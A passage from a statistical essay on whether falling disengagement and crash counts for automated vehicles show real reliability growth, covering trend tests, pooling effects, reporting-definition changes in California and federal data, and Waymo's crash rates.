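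An older correction uses the distances between failures. In *A Class of Tests for Trend in Time Censored Recurrent Event Data*, Kvaløy and Lindqvist (2019) recount how Lewis and Robinson noticed in 1974 that the Laplace test often found trends where none could exist, particularly when the gaps between events varied more than a Poisson process allows. Lewis and Robinson divided the Laplace statistic by the coefficient of variation of the gaps, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. At a constant Poisson rate the coefficient is 1, so the statistic stays the same. A coefficient of 1.73 has the same effect as an overdispersion factor of 3.

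The corrected test has a broader null hypothesis, a renewal process, in which each gap between failures is drawn independently from one fixed distribution of any shape. But the correction makes a real fall in the failure rate harder to detect, because such a fall lengthens the later gaps, and this unevenness raises the measured coefficient of variation.

### Smoothing, start dates and repeated looks

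Most people judge a trend from a chart, and whoever draws the chart makes choices that can create an apparent fall or make a fall look larger.

Smoothing is the most common of these choices. Suppose a fleet drives the same distance every month and records 10, 10, 22, 10, 10 and 10 events. The monthly chart shows one bad month. The three-month moving averages are 14, 14, 14 and 10, which look like a steady high rate followed by an improvement. Neighbouring averages share two of their three months, so one chance fluctuation affects several points in a row. An analyst who runs a trend test on the averages as if they were independent will find far too many trends. In their chart of the California data, Pan and colleagues sensibly draw the monthly rates as thin lines under the three-month averages.

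The choice of start date can have a larger effect. If a fleet averages ten events a month with no trend, the worst month in a year will have about 15 events on average, by chance alone. A chart that starts with that month will usually show a drop of about a third by the next month, even if the vehicles have not changed. Companies can have innocent reasons to start a chart in a bad month, such as having begun a repair programme in response to it. The rate would probably have dropped even without the repairs.

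Testing a record repeatedly raises the chance of finding a trend that isn't there. A test at the 5 percent level gives a false alarm in one trendless record out of twenty. Someone who applies it to twelve independent trendless records has a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm. Monthly tests of one growing log use overlapping data, so the chance after twelve of them is lower than 46 percent but well above 5 percent. The problem is worse if the company publishes its chart only when the curve looks good.

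The remedy for all three is to fix the start date, the length of the record and the test before looking at the data. Kvaløy and Lindqvist make this point about a test for trends that reverse, which requires the analyst to supply the turning point. They advise choosing it beforehand, perhaps from knowledge of the seasons, because choosing it from the data invalidates the test's probabilities. If the analyst ends the record at a failure instead of at a mileage fixed in advance, they have to leave that last failure out of the count in the Laplace formula. Dropping a long stretch without failures from the end of a log can also bias the result, because that stretch is part of the evidence.

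### Pooling vehicles with different failure rates

A failure rate can fall by more than chance would explain even if no vehicle has improved. Frank Proschan showed this in *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate* (1963), using records of air-conditioning failures on a fleet of Boeing 720 airliners. The intervals between failures on each aircraft were consistent with a constant rate, but the rates differed between aircraft. When Proschan pooled the intervals from the whole fleet, the hazard rate fell as the time since the last failure increased. He proved that mixing units with constant but different rates always produces such a fall.

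The reason is a kind of sorting. Imagine 1,000 vehicles that fail once per thousand miles on average and 1,000 that fail three times per thousand miles. The operator withdraws each vehicle at its first failure. After t thousand miles, a fraction exp(−t) of the better vehicles and exp(−3t) of the worse ones are still driving, so the average failure rate of the remaining vehicles is

h(t) = [exp(−t) + 3·exp(−3t)] / [exp(−t) + exp(−3t)]

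| Miles per vehicle | Better vehicles left | Worse vehicles left | Average failures per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2.00 |
| 500 | 607 | 223 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 50 | 1.24 |
| 2,000 | 135 | 2 | 1.04 |

The average failure rate falls from 2 to about 1.24 in the first 1,000 miles, even though each vehicle's own rate stays constant. At each point, the average falls at a speed equal to the variance of the rates among the vehicles still driving, so it stops falling only when those vehicles all have the same rate.

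Companies don't normally withdraw a test car at its first disengagement. If every car in this mixed fleet went back on the road and drove the same distance, the fleet's rate would stay at 2. Pooling can make events per mile fall only if the less reliable vehicles drive a shrinking share of the miles.

That could easily happen when a company replaces an old model with a new one. Suppose the invented fleet has older cars with 0.50 events per thousand miles and newer cars with 0.10, and that neither model ever improves. If the older cars drive 75 percent of the miles in the first block and 45, 25 and 5 percent in the next three, the fleet's rate will be 0.40, 0.28, 0.20 and 0.12, as in the log. Passengers in the last block get a more reliable ride on average, but nobody has repaired a fault, and once the older cars are gone the rate will stay at 0.10.

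A test on the fleet's totals can't distinguish a fall caused by pooling from one caused by repair, but a test that keeps the vehicles separate can. The analyst compares each vehicle's failures with that vehicle's own mileage and then combines the results. Lindqvist (2014) gives a small example with three systems in his lecture slides *TMA4275 Lifetime Analysis*. The first runs for 20 units of time and fails at 5, 12 and 17, the second runs for 30 and fails at 9 and 23, and the third runs for 10 and fails at 4. The Military Handbook sums for the three add up to 8.89. Constant failure rates would give 12 on average, and the difference is too small to indicate a trend.

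The null hypothesis here is that each system has a constant rate, which may differ between systems. Some software instead tests whether all the systems share one constant rate. Kvaløy and Lindqvist point out that rejecting this stricter hypothesis doesn't establish a trend, because each system's rate may be constant but different from the others.

### A falling estimate for an unchanged system

The published number may also be an estimate that falls because the analyst has learned more. This is easiest to see in a Bayesian calculation. A convenient prior for the failure rate is the gamma distribution with shape 1 and rate 10 thousand miles, which has about the same weight as having already seen one failure in 10,000 miles. After n failures in t thousand miles, the estimated failure rate is

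(1 + n)/(10 + t)

Before any driving, the estimate is 0.1 failures per thousand miles. With no failures, it drops to 0.05 after 10,000 miles, 0.02 after 40,000 and 0.01 after 90,000. Plotted against mileage, these numbers would look like a very good growth curve even if the company had frozen the software on the first day. If the true rate was 0.01 all along, the chance of driving 90,000 miles without a failure was about 41 percent, so this record is ordinary for a system that never changed.

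The calculation is closely related to Proschan's, with a mixed set of possible failure rates in place of a mixed batch of vehicles. Each failure-free mile makes the high rates less believable. Non-Bayesian limits fall in a similar way. With no failures, the 95 percent upper limit on the rate is about 3 divided by the mileage, so it falls from 0.3 per thousand miles after 10,000 miles to 0.033 after 90,000.

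A lower estimated failure rate is a good reason to trust the vehicle more, but it isn't evidence that the vehicle is becoming more reliable. To find out whether it is, an analyst has to estimate the rate separately for earlier and later driving and compare the results. Ninety thousand miles without a failure can't reveal an improvement, because both halves have zero failures.

### California disengagements by vehicle

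California's disengagement reports for December 2017 to November 2019 are a useful historical test of these ideas because two groups of statisticians have analysed them in different ways. The vehicles and software are long out of date, so the results can't be used to judge the fleets on the road now.

Min, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, chose the four companies with extensive road testing in those two years. From December 2017 the reports gave the exact date of each disengagement, together with the monthly mileage of each car. In their model, vehicle i has an intensity on day t of

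λᵢ(t) = λ₀(t)·xᵢ(t)

Here xᵢ(t) is the distance the car drove that day, in thousands of miles. The researchers approximated it by spreading each month's mileage evenly across its days. The baseline λ₀(t) is the number of events per thousand miles, which can change over calendar time. Accounting for mileage keeps a month with more driving from looking less reliable just because more events occurred.

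The researchers fitted three standard formulas for the baseline, including Musa and Okumoto's. They also fitted a spline, a flexible curve built from smooth pieces, which can follow bumps that a simple formula would miss. To check whether some cars were more prone to failure than others, they multiplied each car's intensity by a random factor with a mean of 1 and tested whether the factor's variance was zero. A small p-value would have been evidence that the cars differed.

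| Company | Vehicles | Events per vehicle | Events per 1,000 miles, start | Events per 1,000 miles, end | p-value for differences between vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 123 | 1.8 | about 0.1 | about 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Cruise | 304 | 0.5 | about 0.2 | about 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Pony AI | 23 | 1.9 | about 10 | about 0.1 | 0.72 |
| Zoox | 32 | 1.8 | about 0.6 | about 0.6 | 0.88 |

The rates come from the best-fitting formula for each company. They fall for Waymo, Cruise and Pony AI and stay flat for Zoox. Min and colleagues conclude that automated vehicles were becoming more reliable overall.

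The analysis found no sign of differences between cars, which counts against pooling as the explanation. This isn't strong evidence, because most of the fleets had fewer than two events per car, and Cruise had about one event for every two cars. With so few events, it is hard to tell a fairly unreliable car from an unlucky one.

Pony AI's hundredfold improvement deserves particular caution. Min and colleagues report that all of the company's events in roughly the first 200 days came from two cars, which drove only about 10 miles a day. The company had only 43 events, so the steep part of its curve depends heavily on those two cars, which may have had unusual faults or an unusual assignment. None of the three formulas fit Pony AI's event counts well, and the spline's uncertainty band was very wide.

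Even the bands may be too narrow for the smaller fleets. In the researchers' simulations, a 95 percent band contained the true curve less than 95 percent of the time when the fleet was small. Coverage came close to 95 percent only with more than about 200 vehicles, and Cruise was the only company with a fleet that large.

For Waymo, the spline fitted clearly better than any of the formulas, even after a penalty for its extra flexibility. It also rose and fell considerably. The researchers compared it with a model that used a separate constant rate for each month, and concluded that most of the bumps came from the data, not the spline. Waymo's rate therefore seems to have changed unevenly, which the smooth halving in the table doesn't show.

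### The same disengagements by month

In September 2026 Pan and colleagues published a simpler analysis of the same 479 events. They added up each company's events and miles by month and assumed that the expected number of events per mile changes by a constant percentage each month:

expected events in month t = (miles in month t) × exp(α + βt)

This β is a slope per calendar month and is unrelated to the exponent in Crow's model. A slope of −0.072 means the rate falls by about 7 percent a month. The paper counts any slope below zero as reliability growth, although the slope measures only the change in disengagements per mile, whatever the cause.

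The researchers then measured the overdispersion of the monthly counts and multiplied the standard errors by its square root.

| Company | Events | Overdispersion factor | Monthly slope | Corrected standard error | Change in rate per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 2.03 | −0.021 | 0.016 | −2.1% |
| Cruise | 154 | 1.09 | −0.072 | 0.012 | −7.0% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 2.99 | −0.146 | 0.042 | −13.6% |
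| Zoox | 58 | 1.12 | +0.008 | 0.023 | +0.8% |

Cruise's slope is six standard errors below zero and Pony AI's is about three and a half below, so chance is a poor explanation for either decline. Zoox shows no trend, but it drove so few miles that a moderate one would be hard to detect. The value of 3 assumed for the invented fleet is realistic, since Pony AI's factor is 2.99.

The correction matters most for Waymo. Before it, the standard error was 0.011 and the slope looked weakly negative. With the corrected error of 0.016, the 95 percent interval for the slope runs from about −0.052 to +0.010. Over the 23 months between the first and last months of the record, that range corresponds to anything from a 70 percent fall to a 27 percent rise. Pan and colleagues conclude that the honest response would have been to keep monitoring rather than report progress.

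Min and colleagues had described the same Waymo record as a decline from about 0.1 to 0.05 events per thousand miles. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because the halving comes from a best-fitting curve, which can slope downwards even when the slope is not distinguishable from zero. Their results on variation are also compatible. Min and colleagues looked for cars that were consistently worse than others, whereas the monthly factor of 2.03 also reflects bad months across the whole fleet. A problematic software release could cause such a month without making any one car stand out. Months like that would also explain why the spline fitted Waymo's data so much better than a smooth formula.

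Multiplying the standard errors allows for the extra variation but doesn't explain it. Pan and colleagues suggest changes in routes, changes in fleet make-up and clustered months as possible causes, any of which could call for a different model. Their monthly totals also combine all vehicles, so the two cars behind Pony AI's early events can't be distinguished from the rest of the fleet. Pony AI's slope of −0.146 is good evidence that its disengagement rate fell, but it can't distinguish a better driving system from a change in which cars were driven.

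## Whether the same events are counted throughout

A trend test can make chance an unlikely explanation for a falling count, but the count also depends on what people record. Somebody has to notice an event, decide that it belongs in the log and report it to whoever compiles the figures. Premise 2 requires these steps to stay the same throughout the record. It also requires the miles in the denominator to be those in which the events could have happened.

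### A falling count from an unchanged vehicle

Suppose the invented fleet never improves, and its software makes 40 mistakes that fit the company's definition of an event in every 100,000 miles. The company reports all of them in the first block, 70 percent in the second, 50 percent in the third and 30 percent in the fourth.

| Miles driven | Actual events | Share reported | Reported events | Reported events per 1,000 miles |
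|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–100,000 | 40 | 100% | 40 | 0.40 |
| 100,000–200,000 | 40 | 70% | 28 | 0.28 |
| 200,000–300,000 | 40 | 50% | 20 | 0.20 |
| 300,000–400,000 | 40 | 30% | 12 | 0.12 |

The reported counts match the original log, so every calculation that uses them gives the same result as before. Duane's α is still 0.34, even though the engineers in this case have repaired nothing.

The intensity of logged failures is p(t)·λ(t), where λ(t) is the true failure intensity and p(t) is the share of failures that reach the log. An analyst who has only the log can't separate the two. If the share halves over the period of the record, a 70 percent fall in logged failures corresponds to a 40 percent fall in actual failures. Conversely, a company that installs better recording equipment may catch more of its vehicles' mistakes, and its log will then understate any improvement.

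### What a disengagement records

For annual reports, the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as a deactivation of the autonomous mode when a failure of the technology is detected or when safe operation requires the test driver to take immediate manual control. The company had to state whether the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger started each disengagement, and describe the circumstances in plain language.

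A vehicle starts a disengagement when its monitoring reaches a limit that the developers chose. For instance, it might hand over control when two sensors disagree about the distance to a lorry for more than half a second. If the developers change the limit to a full second, the vehicle will hand over less often, even though its sensors disagree as much as before. The new limit may be sensible if most of the short disagreements were harmless. Adding a monitor can increase the number of disengagements while making the vehicle safer.

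Each disengagement by a safety driver reflects a guess about what the vehicle was going to do. If the driver brakes for a cyclist, nobody finds out on the road whether the vehicle would have braked too. The number of disengagements depends on the instructions drivers are given. A company might tell its drivers to take over whenever a cyclist comes within two metres, and a year later tell them to wait and see whether the vehicle leaves enough room. Drivers may also start to wait longer on their own, because they have come to trust the vehicle or stopped paying close attention. Either change would lower the count while making the testing more dangerous.

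Counting the two types separately can help explain a fall in the total. Suppose the vehicle started 10 of the invented fleet's 40 disengagements in the first block and 10 of the 12 in the last. Disengagements by drivers would have dropped from 30 to 2, while those by the vehicle would not have changed. This would be a good reason to ask whether the drivers' instructions had changed, but it wouldn't prove that they had, because engineers may have fixed exactly the mistakes that drivers notice and the vehicle's monitoring misses.

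### Discretion and incentives

The company also decides which takeovers fit the definition, and California's definition could be read in more than one way. The *Final Statement of Reasons*, in which California's Department of Motor Vehicles justifies its new rules, describes the old requirement as covering any deactivation of the autonomous mode, including precautionary and routine ones. But the text of the old rule covers only detected failures and takeovers that safe operation requires. One company could reasonably have reported every takeover, while another reported only those its staff judged necessary after watching the recordings. If a company switched from the first reading to the second, its published rate would fall that year.

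Companies had some reason to prefer the narrower reading, because the reports were public and outsiders used them to compare developers. The California DMV warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), its press release on the reports for December 2024 to November 2025, that the reports are not designed for such comparisons. Inside a company, there can be an incentive to count more events, because engineers who want examples to learn from may ask drivers to take over early and record everything.

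According to the same press release, companies did not have to report disengagements from driving under a deployment permit, which a company needs for commercial service. So when a company moved a well-practised district from testing into commercial service, its miles and any disengagements there left the record. The remaining test miles might be harder on average, so the published rate could rise even though the software was the same in both places.

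### What disengagements are still good for

People who use disengagement data usually defend it on the grounds that disengagements are frequent enough to analyse. Suppose a fleet's disengagements fall from 40 to 20 over two equal distances. That fall is about 2.5 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. If the same fleet's crashes fall from 4 to 2, the proportion is identical, but the fall is only 0.8 standard errors and tells the company almost nothing. Recording as many crashes as disengagements would take ten times the mileage, and the software would have changed many times by then.

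The defence is strongest inside a company, where engineers have the recordings and can keep the definition fixed. If the definition has drifted, they can rescore the old recordings under the current rules. If only 12 of the invented fleet's first 40 events would qualify today, the change in rules explains the whole fall, but if 38 would qualify, it explains very little. Engineers can also replay each takeover in simulation to estimate what the vehicle would have done by itself, although the estimate is only as accurate as the simulated behaviour of other road users.

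Drivers' habits can change even if the written definition of a disengagement stays the same. When a driver doesn't take over, there is no event to score again, so the company has to search the rest of its recordings for moments when the driver should have intervened. Outsiders have neither the recordings nor the instructions given to drivers, so a trend in disengagements is much weaker evidence for them than for the company's own engineers.

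### California's new reports

California has now dropped disengagements as a measure. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a press release of 28 April, announced new rules, some effective at once and others being phased in. In its statement of reasons, the department says it no longer considers disengagements the most meaningful measure of safety. It accepted industry comments that many disengagements are routine or discretionary and don't indicate a failure. The companies making this argument had an interest in reporting less, but the ambiguity in the old definition supports their argument.

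Several other reports replace the annual one.

| Report | Where it applies | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | Testing with a safety driver | The driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation keeps the system from driving reliably |
| Immobilizations | Driverless vehicles | The automation stops driving, and a person may have to move the vehicle |
| Hard braking | Testing on roads with a limit of 35 mph or more | The vehicle brakes at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 m/s |
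| Mileage | Testing on public roads | Miles in autonomous mode each month, under each permit |
| Collisions | Crashes in California | Whatever the federal crash-reporting order of June 2025 covers |

Braking is the most objective of these measures, because a computer can apply the threshold without human judgement. But the count will include correct reactions to other people's mistakes, and the department raised the threshold partly because an earlier draft would have counted too many harmless manoeuvres. The count also depends on the speed limit, so a fleet that moves from 35 mph roads to 30 mph roads can brake just as hard and report nothing.

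Deciding what counts as a system failure still requires judgement. If a vehicle misreads a half-hidden stop sign and drives on until its safety driver brakes, one company may call this a malfunction and another may call it a precautionary takeover, because no part has broken and no alarm has sounded. Companies therefore keep some of the discretion they used to have over what "safe operation" requires, but now they use it to decide what counts as a "malfunction".

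The change puts a break in every California series. Suppose the invented fleet's next 100,000 miles go like its last, with 12 takeovers, but only 4 of them count as system failures under the new definition. A chart that joined the old reports to the new ones would show the rate dropping from 0.12 to 0.04 events per thousand miles. An analyst could link the two series by counting the same miles under both definitions and multiplying the old rates by the share of events that still count. But with 4 out of 12, the 95 percent interval for the true share runs from about 10 to 65 percent. The link would be nearly useless for a fleet this small, so it is safer to start a new chart.

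The public data reported under the old and new rules may not overlap. The last annual disengagement reports cover test driving through November 2025. The new reporting of failures, immobilizations, braking and mileage begins 120 days after the rules take effect, so it can't start before late August 2026. That seems to leave about nine months of test driving that neither set of reports covers.

### The federal crash order before and after June 2025

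Crash counts don't depend on the safety driver's guesses, but they have a reporting threshold too. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports that the federal order of 2021 at first covered any physical contact involving an automated vehicle if the automation had been engaged within 30 seconds of the crash, so a parking-gate arm coming down on a roof could produce a crash report. The third amendment to the order, in effect since 16 June 2025, added minimum amounts of property damage similar to those for police reports. During the years of the study, the police-report minimums were $1,000 in California and Texas and $300 in Arizona.

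The older data suggest how large the break could be. The researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged 577 of them, or 78 percent, too minor for a reasonable person to report to the police. If the new threshold removed all crashes of that kind, the count would immediately fall by more than three quarters. The real drop is probably smaller. Many drivers don't report crashes that exceed the legal threshold, so the researchers' test sets a higher bar than the law does. A scrape that breaks an exposed sensor can also cost far more than $1,000. In the release notes to its safety data, Waymo (2025) lists separate federal data files for the second and third amendments, so an analyst can at least see where the reporting rules changed.

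California's crash form used to cover property damage of any amount. The state's new rules instead follow the June 2025 federal order, and will keep following that version even if the federal government withdraws it. Counts based on state forms therefore change which crashes they include in 2026, a year later than counts based on federal reports.

The federal data also contain duplicates. Teoh and colleagues found only 977 separate incidents in 1,692 records, partly because two companies often had to report the same crash. When a Waymo vehicle crashed with a test driver on board, both Waymo and the contractor that handled its test drivers reported it. A count of records rather than incidents will therefore fall once Waymo takes its test drivers out, even if the vehicles crash as often as before.

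### Waymo's collisions in Los Angeles

News reports in October 2026 gave two seemingly conflicting accounts of Waymo's record in Los Angeles. *Waymo Robotaxi* (Song, 2026) cites a Los Angeles Times analysis that found the company's collisions in Los Angeles County had risen from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025. Waymo replied that its collision rate was still falling, and the article gives that rate as about 57 per million miles in 2023, 13.7 in 2024, 6.7 in 2025 and under 6 in 2026. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) attributes the county counts to the California Autonomous Vehicle Crash Dashboard, which the researcher Matthew Raifman and his colleagues built from government data.

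The rates are published without the mileage used to calculate them, but most of it can be worked out. Waymo reported 0.14 million driverless miles in Los Angeles in 2023 and 5.03 million in 2024, figures that Teoh and colleagues cite. Dividing the county's 69 crashes in 2024 by 5.03 gives 13.7, the published rate. That rate is therefore almost certainly the county's crashes per million driverless miles Waymo drove in Los Angeles, and it describes one metropolitan area, not the whole company. The same division gives the missing entries for the other years, marked "implied" in the table.

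| Year | Collisions | Driverless miles | Collisions per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About 8 (implied) | 0.14 million | 57 |
| 2024 | 69 | 5.03 million | 13.7 |
| 2025 | 219 | About 33 million (implied) | 6.7 |
| 2026, to early October | 186 | More than 31 million (implied) | Under 6 |

Both accounts can be true, because collisions roughly tripled between 2024 and 2025 while mileage grew about six and a half times, so collisions per mile fell. The number of collisions matters to a city that has to deal with them, but the rate is the relevant figure for reliability growth.

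The starting rate of 57 collisions per million miles is imprecise because it comes from only about eight collisions in 140,000 miles. One collision more or fewer would change it by about 7. If the collisions followed a Poisson process, the 95 percent interval for the underlying rate would run from about 25 to 113 per million miles. Even 25 is far above 6, so chance doesn't explain the whole fall, but the size of the drop in the first year is too uncertain to rely on heavily.

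A more serious problem is that the numerator and the denominator may cover different driving. The denominator contains only driverless miles. If the numerator also contains crashes with a safety driver on board, the rate is too high, and the error is largest when driverless service is just beginning. Let D be the driverless miles and S the supervised miles in a year, and suppose that both kinds of driving have the same crash rate c. The published rate is then

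c·(D + S)/D = c + c·S/D

As D grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, and the rate falls even though c stays the same. If c were 6 per million miles and Waymo drove 1.2 million supervised miles in the area every year (an illustrative figure), the published rate would be 57 in 2023, 7.4 in 2024 and 6.2 in 2025. The mismatch alone could therefore produce the reported 57. It doesn't reproduce the 13.7 reported for 2024, which would need about 6.5 million supervised miles that year, so something else must have raised the 2024 figure or lowered the later ones.

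The numerator appears to be broader than the denominator. Teoh and colleagues removed incidents that happened on private property, weren't really crashes or involved a person driving. That left 54 crashes in Los Angeles for all companies from July 2021 to December 2024, still including those of supervised vehicles. The dashboard lists 69 for Waymo in 2024 alone. Part of the difference may be geographical, because the county contains cities such as Santa Monica that a count for Los Angeles could leave out. Across all cities, about a quarter of Waymo's crashes in the study happened with a driver on board or with the type of operator unknown, and the share in Los Angeles in 2023 could easily have been higher.

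In the same study, the trend depends on which crashes are counted. When the count included only driverless Waymo crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police, Los Angeles had none in 2023 and six in 2024. That rate rose from zero to 1.19 per million miles in the same year that the published rate fell by three quarters. The rise could easily be due to chance, because a fleet with a constant rate of 1.19 would have an 85 percent chance of driving its first 140,000 miles without such a crash. But the comparison shows that the steep early fall in the published rate depends on crashes too minor to report to the police, or on crashes with a driver in the car.

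The fall from 13.7 to 6.7 is harder to dismiss. It is based on 69 and 219 collisions and is about five standard errors from no change, if the collisions are independent. However, the federal threshold changed in the middle of 2025, and the Los Angeles Times used both federal and state records, so the change may affect some of the count. If the whole count came from federal reports, and two thirds of the year's miles came after the change, the new threshold would have had to remove about 77 percent of reports to produce the whole fall. If it had, the rate for 2026, with the threshold in force all year, should have dropped to about 3. Song's "below 6" presumably means between 5 and 6, so the threshold can explain some of the fall but probably not all of it.

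A better series would apply one definition to driverless crashes and driverless miles throughout. Teoh and colleagues did this for Waymo in all its cities up to the end of 2024, and found that possibly police-reportable crashes fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024. This fall of a third is based on 16 crashes in the first year and 47 in the second, and is only about 1.4 standard errors from no change. Rates fell in both Phoenix and San Francisco, which is mildly encouraging, but the improvement is much smaller and less certain than the one in the Los Angeles figures. Extending the series would take a lot of reading, and the researchers consider the method unsustainable as the number of crashes grows.

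### Crashes that other people cause

Even a consistent crash count mixes the robotaxi's mistakes with everyone else's. Of the 186 collisions in Los Angeles County in 2026, the robotaxi was stationary in 82, or 44 percent. Enrico describes one in which a truck rear-ended a robotaxi that was waiting for a green light. Repairing the driving software would probably not have prevented that collision.

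Including collisions of this kind makes the total less sensitive to improvements in the software. If Waymo's engineers halved the other 104 collisions and these 82 stayed the same, the total would drop by only 28 percent, from 186 to 134. The total can also fall with no change to the vehicles. If human drivers got used to robotaxis and ran into stationary ones half as often, it would drop by 22 percent.

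Crashes that the automated vehicle didn't cause add to the dilution. Teoh and colleagues judged that the vehicle was the main contributor in 52 of their 736 crashes and possibly in 25 more. Preventing all 77 would have reduced the total by about 10 percent. The Los Angeles rate fell by about 90 percent, so unless the early crashes there were very unusual, most of the fall can't have come from the robotaxi causing fewer crashes.

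Some crashes in which another driver hit the robotaxi should still be counted, because a vehicle's behaviour affects how often others run into it. One that brakes late and hard gives the driver behind less time to react. Waymo's driverless vehicles were rear-ended about 40 percent less often per mile than human drivers in two-vehicle crashes, according to Teoh and colleagues, although the 95 percent interval just includes no difference. A robotaxi that was hit while stationary may also have stopped where it shouldn't have. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a crash in which an SUV entering a freeway tried to drive around a Waymo and hit a pickup truck. Whether such a crash counts against the robotaxi depends on why the SUV needed to go around it, and yearly totals don't include that information.

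## What frequent minor events show about rare severe ones

Even when the fall in events is real and the counting is consistent, most of the counted events hurt nobody. A claim about safety therefore also needs premise 6, that severe events fall along with the counted events. The simplest version of this premise is that a fixed share of events are severe, so a 70 percent fall in all events would mean a 70 percent fall in serious injuries.

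### When severe events fall in proportion

The idea that minor events are a guide to severe ones is most plausible when the same faults cause both. Suppose a vehicle sometimes notices cyclists late. Usually it has room to brake hard, but occasionally it hits one. The two outcomes differ by only a few metres, so a repair that halves the late detections should roughly halve both. Zhao and colleagues accept this reasoning up to a point. They regard many disengagements as near misses, and think studying them helps engineers correct flaws before anyone gets hurt.

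Let qᵢ be the share of fault i's failures that cause a serious injury. The total failure intensity is the sum of the φᵢ, and the intensity of serious injuries is the sum of the qᵢφᵢ. If every fault has the same q, the two sums fall by the same proportion, but otherwise the change in serious injuries depends on which faults the engineers repair.

Suppose the invented fleet starts with 0.40 events per thousand miles, and one in 800 of those events involves a serious injury. That is 0.5 serious injuries per million miles. If every fault has the same ratio of serious injuries to events, the repairs that lower the event rate to 0.12 per thousand miles also lower the serious-injury rate to 0.15 per million miles.

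But perhaps all the serious injuries come from a single fault that makes the vehicle misjudge people lying in the road. The engineers repair whatever appears often in the log, but this fault has an 82 percent chance of causing no injury in 400,000 miles. If they don't repair it, the serious-injury rate stays at 0.5 per million miles, while the share of events that are serious rises from one in 800 to one in 240. The two versions of the fleet would produce almost identical logs.

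Adams's figures show why engineers who want to lower a failure count start with the frequent faults, but a fault's frequency doesn't indicate how badly it can hurt someone. A repair can even reduce frequent minor failures while making a rare severe one more likely. For example, if passengers complain about needless braking, the developers might require stronger evidence of an obstacle before the car brakes. The needless stops would disappear, but the car would also brake later for a real pedestrian.

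Backup systems complicate the ratio further. A severe crash often requires the main driving software to make a mistake and a separate safety monitor to miss it. As Zhao and colleagues point out, the monitor's chance of catching a mistake depends on which mistakes the main software makes. If repairs mostly remove mistakes that the monitor would have caught, the main software can improve a lot while the crash rate hardly changes.

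### The bound from zero events

An analyst who doesn't trust the ratio can count severe events directly. Suppose the invented fleet had no serious-injury crashes in its 400,000 miles. The 95 percent upper limit on the crash rate is then about 3 divided by the mileage, because a Poisson process with that rate would produce zero crashes over that distance only 5 percent of the time.

For this fleet, the limit is 7.5 per million miles. That is about 36 times the human benchmark that Waymo uses for the areas it serves, which is about 0.21 crashes causing serious injury or worse per million miles. A fleet that matched the benchmark would have a 92 percent chance of having no such crashes over this distance, and a fleet with ten times the benchmark rate would still have a 43 percent chance.

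To bring the limit down to 0.21, the fleet would have to drive about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash, which is 35 times the distance it has driven so far. If it had one such crash, it would have to drive about 23 million miles. The calculation doesn't use the fall from 40 events to 12, because without premise 6 that fall isn't evidence about serious injuries.

In a June 2026 update, Waymo estimated that a typical driver covering its miles in Atlanta would have been in about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries. Its own vehicles had been in none. A fleet with the same rate of such crashes as human drivers would have about a 30 percent chance of having none over those miles.

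### Very low failure rates

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini set out the general problem in 1993, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. According to Zhao and colleagues, who include Strigini, its main conclusion is that some systems need to be so reliable that demonstrating it by failure-free testing alone is infeasible. One target in aviation is at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Supporting that figure by the same rule would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

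Growth models don't avoid the problem, because repair brings diminishing returns. With a Duane slope of 0.34, the invented fleet has a current intensity of 0.165 events per thousand miles. On the same line, it would have to drive more than 100 trillion miles before the rate of all events fell to 0.21 per million miles. That is about as far as all vehicles in the United States travel in forty years. At a slope of 0.6, close to the best that industry achieves, the fleet would still need about 27 billion miles. An analyst who extrapolated the curve that far would be relying on the formula and hardly at all on the data.

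Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same statistics to road deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). According to Zhao and colleagues, Kalra and Paddock started from the 2013 rate for human drivers, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that it is at least that safe.

Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers takes much longer if the difference is modest. Kalra and Paddock estimate that a fleet with a fatality rate 20 percent below the human one would have to drive about 5 billion miles to show it. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the fleet about 43, a difference just large enough to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

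Both figures hold only if the event rate is constant, which requires an unchanged vehicle in unchanged conditions. No developer tests that way, so adding up miles from different software versions needs a separate justification.

In 2016 these distances seemed too long to drive in practice. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than twelve years to cover 275 million miles. Waymo said in June 2026 that it was driving more than 4 million miles a week. At that rate, 275 million miles would take about sixteen months and five billion miles about 24 years.

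### Waymo's serious and fatal crashes

Waymo reports 271.3 million rider-only miles through June 2026. The crash counts in the first three rows are approximate, derived from the percentage reductions and numbers of crashes avoided that Waymo publishes. The last row instead uses the national death rate from Kalra and Paddock's study. The intervals do not account for uncertainty in the benchmarks.

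| Severity | Waymo's crashes | Expected for human drivers | Waymo as a share of the human figure, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 15–21% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 15–23% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 1–15% |
| Death | At least 2 | About 3 | 8–240% |

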